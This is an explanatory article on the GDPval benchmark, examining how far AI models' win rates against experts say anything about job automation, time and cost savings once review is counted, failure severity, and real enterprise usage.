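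The paper by Patwardhan and colleagues also passed peer review at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Peer reviewers assess whether a method is sound and the conclusions follow, but they do not normally regrade the completed tasks. Acceptance is therefore better evidence for the design of the test than for any particular score.

That review also doesn't cover the scores OpenAI has announced since. OpenAI produces these scores itself, including those for competitors' models, and Brand and Burnham note that the company hasn't said how many people judge each comparison in later rounds. In April 2026, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 almost five points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis' original rankings, which use AI judges, put GPT-5.5 ahead of the same model by 16 Elo points, according to a July 2026 snapshot in systems-analysis.ru's wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*. That lead corresponds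 to winning about 52% of comparisons and is within the margin of error. The outside ranking therefore doesn't suggest that OpenAI put the wrong model first, but it offers little support for a clear lead.

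## Do high win rates mean that jobs can be automated?

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had matched or beaten the experts in 74% of its comparisons. Inferring from that figure that AI can do 74% of jobs takes two steps, and both are doubtful.

A win rate doesn't show how reliably a model can do any particular task. A model that matches experts in 74% of comparisons might match them every time on 74% of tasks and never on the rest, or it might have a 74% chance of matching them on every task. In the first case, an employer who knew which tasks the model did well could hand those over. In the second, someone would have to check all of its work. Concluding that a model can automate a job also assumes that the job consists only of tasks like those in GDPval.

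Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came close to taking the second step in September 2025. In issue 429 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he imagined standing in Washington with a giant sign warning that AI companies were testing their systems at "operating a broad variety of jobs in the economy" and that the systems were already great at it. But he didn't estimate what share of jobs AI could do, and he wrote in the same issue that the economic effects would depend on how fast AI spreads and how capable it becomes.

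Ethan Mollick rejected the inference that same month. In One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, he wrote that AI was not ready to replace human jobs, at least not soon, because GDPval measured "not jobs but tasks". His own job as a professor includes teaching, research, administration and supporting students. If AI took over one of these, he would spend his time differently but still have a job.

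OpenAI also cautions against inferring from high win rates that jobs can be automated. Patwardhan and colleagues said that most jobs are more than a list of tasks, and warned that people could misuse the results to make "premature claims about job replacement". They added that employers should not use the results to decide whom to hire or fire. It remains unclear how much of a job GDPval's tasks cover and how much labour a high-scoring model would save.

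### How much of a job the tasks cover

An occupation qualifies for GDPval if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, so up to 40% can be physical work that GDPval never tests. Suppose an occupation is right at the threshold, and AI matches the experts on 74% of the digital part:

0.60 × 0.74 ≈ 0.44

AI would then match experts on 44% of the job's tasks. Even this figure holds only if GDPval's tasks represent all of the occupation's digital work. Someone would also still have to decide which tasks needed doing, combine the results with work from the other 56%, and take responsibility for the outcome.

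The assumption about digital work is doubtful. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the gold subset covers 208 of 1,470 tasks in O*NET, or 14%. (The 1,470 are probably just the tasks listed for GDPval's 44 occupations, since the whole database has more than 18,000.) The subset covers a larger share of O*NET's work activities, 26 of 41, but these are broad categories such as "getting information". The paper's claim that GDPval covers the majority of work activities relies on these categories.

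GDPval's low coverage matters more because its tasks aren't a random sample. An opinion poll can represent a country by questioning very few people if they are chosen at random, but GDPval deliberately leaves out some kinds of work, such as communication between people. It can test a model on writing a social worker's report, but not on talking with a worried parent. The model's score on the report is weak evidence of how it would handle the conversation.

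O*NET also misses some of what people do at work. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Stanford project in which researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in the database. So even a benchmark that covered every O*NET task would leave out part of these jobs.

GDPval still covers more kinds of work than other benchmarks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, had GPT-5 match the tasks in 43 benchmarks to O*NET's categories. GDPval's 220 public tasks covered 58.5% of skills, more than any other benchmark. They also covered 47.8% of work domains, tied for first with GAIA, a test of general-purpose AI assistants. All 43 benchmarks together covered only 56.5% of the domains.

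The 47.8% is the share of O*NET's job families covered (11 of 23), not of all work. A job family is a broad group such as legal work or management, and it seems to count as covered if even one task falls within it. Wang and colleagues also found that benchmarks in general neglect interaction with other people, which most occupations involve.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a stricter standard, counting an occupation as covered only if at least one of its tasks has five or more benchmark prompts. By that standard, the 29 benchmarks in Mercor's index cover fewer than a quarter of US occupations. Mercor sells expert-written tasks to AI developers, so it benefits from pointing out such gaps, but its finding is consistent with the academic one.

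SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, has the opposite complaint, that GDPval tries to cover too much of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from the few sectors where the most capable models pay off best. They therefore call it a "mistake" to build a general benchmark around shares of GDP or O*NET's list of occupations. Their own benchmark, released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 domains, according to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site. The domains include chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. SemiAnalysis deliberately left out insurance and two of GDPval's nine sectors, government and real estate.

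The best model scores 12% on GDPx, and almost every model scores zero in finance and law. SemiAnalysis wanted tasks that the best models usually fail, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do only 12% of valuable work. GDPx is probably the better guide to which model is ahead on very hard problems. But it leaves out most ordinary office work, so it is even less suited than GDPval to estimating how many jobs AI could affect.

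### What checking does to the savings

In its September 2025 announcement, OpenAI said models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It cautioned that these figures left out the human oversight, repeated attempts and integration that a real workplace would need. Clark repeated the figures without mentioning this caveat.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what happens when a person checks the work. In their simplest scenario, a professional gives the task to a model, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task from scratch. The average time per task is then

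M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time needed to review its work, w is the win rate and H is the time a person needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, H was 404 minutes, R was 109 minutes and w was 39%. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the experts, so M was about 4.5 minutes:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional saves 44 minutes out of 404. The 90-fold advantage shrinks to 1.12-fold, and the cost advantage falls from 474-fold to 1.18-fold.

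A higher win rate helps considerably. The first two rows of this table reproduce OpenAI's results. The other rows use the same formula with later scores, but keep GPT-5's working and review times.

| Win rate used | Average minutes per task | Speed relative to a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 | 0.87× |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.12× |
| 60% (GPT-5.2 Pro, wins only) | 275 | 1.47× |
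| 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, wins and ties) | 218 | 1.85× |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5, wins and ties) | 175 | 2.3× |
| 100% | 114 | 3.6× |

With GPT-4o, professionals would have lost time, because they would have reviewed so much work that they then had to redo. The last row shows that even if a model never lost, people would work only 3.6 times faster as long as they spent 109 minutes checking each result. Beyond that point, faster checking would save more time than better models.

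If the professional keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, the gains rise to 1.39 times in speed and 1.63 times in cost. One Useful Thing described these as "forty percent faster and sixty percent cheaper". The second figure is too high, because a 1.63-fold cost advantage means the work costs 39% less.

OpenAI calculated these savings with a formula rather than by timing professionals working with GPT-5. Several of the formula's simplifications make AI look less useful than it might be. The formula includes the review of the model's work but not of a person's, although supervisors check people's work too. It also assumes that people try AI on every task, when they could use it only for the tasks it does well.

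Other simplifications make AI look better than it is. The formula leaves out the time it takes to write the detailed request. It also assumes that the reviewer can tell when the work isn't good enough, but a reviewer in an office usually wouldn't have a human version to compare it with, as GDPval's graders did.

Using averages may affect the estimate for GPT-5 most. Models do worse on longer tasks, so the tasks that a person has to redo probably take longer than 404 minutes on average. If they took 18% longer than that, GPT-5 would save no time. The newer models' time savings would be affected less, because people would redo far fewer tasks.

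### How bad the failures are

The formula also treats every loss as worthless. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losses were. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong if used, as with a mistaken diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", or unfit for use. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", at about 48%. In the other 23%, the experts preferred GPT-5's version.

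In about 71% of ratings, graders judged GPT-5's losing work usable or better. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so only around 18% of its work overall was unfit for use. If professionals redid only that 18%, they would work about 2.2 times as fast as they would alone, instead of 1.12 times. A win rate measures how often AI's work is as good as an expert's, but employers often accept lower-quality work.

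The catastrophic failures weaken the case for automation. They make up just under 2% of GPT-5's work, or about one task in 55. By OpenAI's figures, trying GPT-5 first saves about $54 per task. If reviewers missed all the catastrophic failures, an average loss of about $3,000 from each would wipe out the savings. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost that much, though a bad slide deck rarely would. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis leaves out such losses.

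The 2% may be too low, because the experts rated only the work that had already lost. Work with a dangerous error could have counted as a win if the first grader overlooked the error. The paper also gives no comparable figure for the human experts, who presumably make some dangerous mistakes too. These ratings are for GPT-5, so they don't show whether later models fail less badly or only less often.

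### Could AI cut jobs without doing whole jobs?

Mollick's distinction between tasks and jobs is sound, but it doesn't show that jobs are safe. Suppose that 60% of a team's working hours go on digital tasks like GDPval's, and that AI makes those hours 2.3 times as productive, as in the table's row for GPT-5.5. The team could then do the same work in about 66% of the time:

0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 0.66

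Although AI could not do any one worker's job, an employer with ten such workers could manage with seven, or keep all ten and take on more work. GDPval can't predict which would happen, because that depends on how much more work customers would buy at a lower price. With GPT-5's 1.12-fold advantage, the same calculation gives a saving of only about 6%, so the progress in scores since 2025 could matter a great deal even if the jobs remain.

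This example is optimistic about AI because OpenAI's 60% threshold doesn't measure working hours, and much of a person's digital work is less self-contained than GDPval's tasks.

AI can also change a field by making a single task much faster. One Useful Thing describes how Mollick gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an economics paper and its data and asked it to reproduce the findings. Claude translated the statistical code into another programming language and reported that the results held up. Mollick spot-checked the work and had GPT-5 Pro check it too. Researchers seldom do this work, partly because it takes many hours by hand, so AI might not replace anyone by doing it.

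Mollick also had Claude turn one corporate memo into 17 PowerPoint presentations, to show that AI can produce work nobody needs as easily as useful work. GDPval scores don't measure this difference, because every task in the test presupposes that the deliverable is worth making.

### Do the scores track real use?

Even without covering whole jobs, GDPval is informative if AI becomes more useful at work whenever its scores on the test rise. OpenAI has looked for such a link in its own customer data.

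OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, studies how people with ChatGPT Business or Enterprise accounts use the company's most capable reasoning models. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, the average active user's weekly requests to these models grew 3.5-fold, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold.

Mokski and Sarkar then compared 19 types of department, such as engineering, sales and administration. For each, they measured how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GDPval and how fast the top models' share of the department's requests had grown. Departments with larger GDPval gains tended to shift towards the top models faster. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

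A correlation of 0.34 is weak, and means that GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments. With only 19 departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 15% of the time. Mokski and Sarkar acknowledged that how much people use a model also depends on things that benchmarks don't capture.

The study also doesn't show that better scores caused the growth. Technical staff already used the top models more than other staff, and they may adopt any new model sooner. If GPT-5.6 also improved most at technical work, the two trends would coincide even if nobody noticed the improvement. We also can't tell from heavier use whether the work was good or whether it replaced anyone's labour.

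Independent research suggests that AI's capability only partly explains who uses it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers and compared their AI use with exposure scores, which estimate how much AI could affect each occupation or task. The scores explained some of the differences in use, but far from all. AI use spans many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. Workers with nearly the same duties, and presumably access to similar models, often differ in whether they use AI.

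Hong and colleagues suggest other reasons why AI's economic impact seems to lag behind its benchmark scores. Many benchmarks compare models with earlier models instead of with people, or include only work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. GDPval largely avoids the first two problems but is vulnerable to the third.

A more direct check would be to see whether employment or working hours later fell in the occupations where AI scored highest. Patwardhan and colleagues published win rates for each of the 44 occupations, but no published study appears to have made this comparison. Each rate is based on only five tasks, so a study would probably need results from all 1,320 tasks to detect a small or moderate effect.
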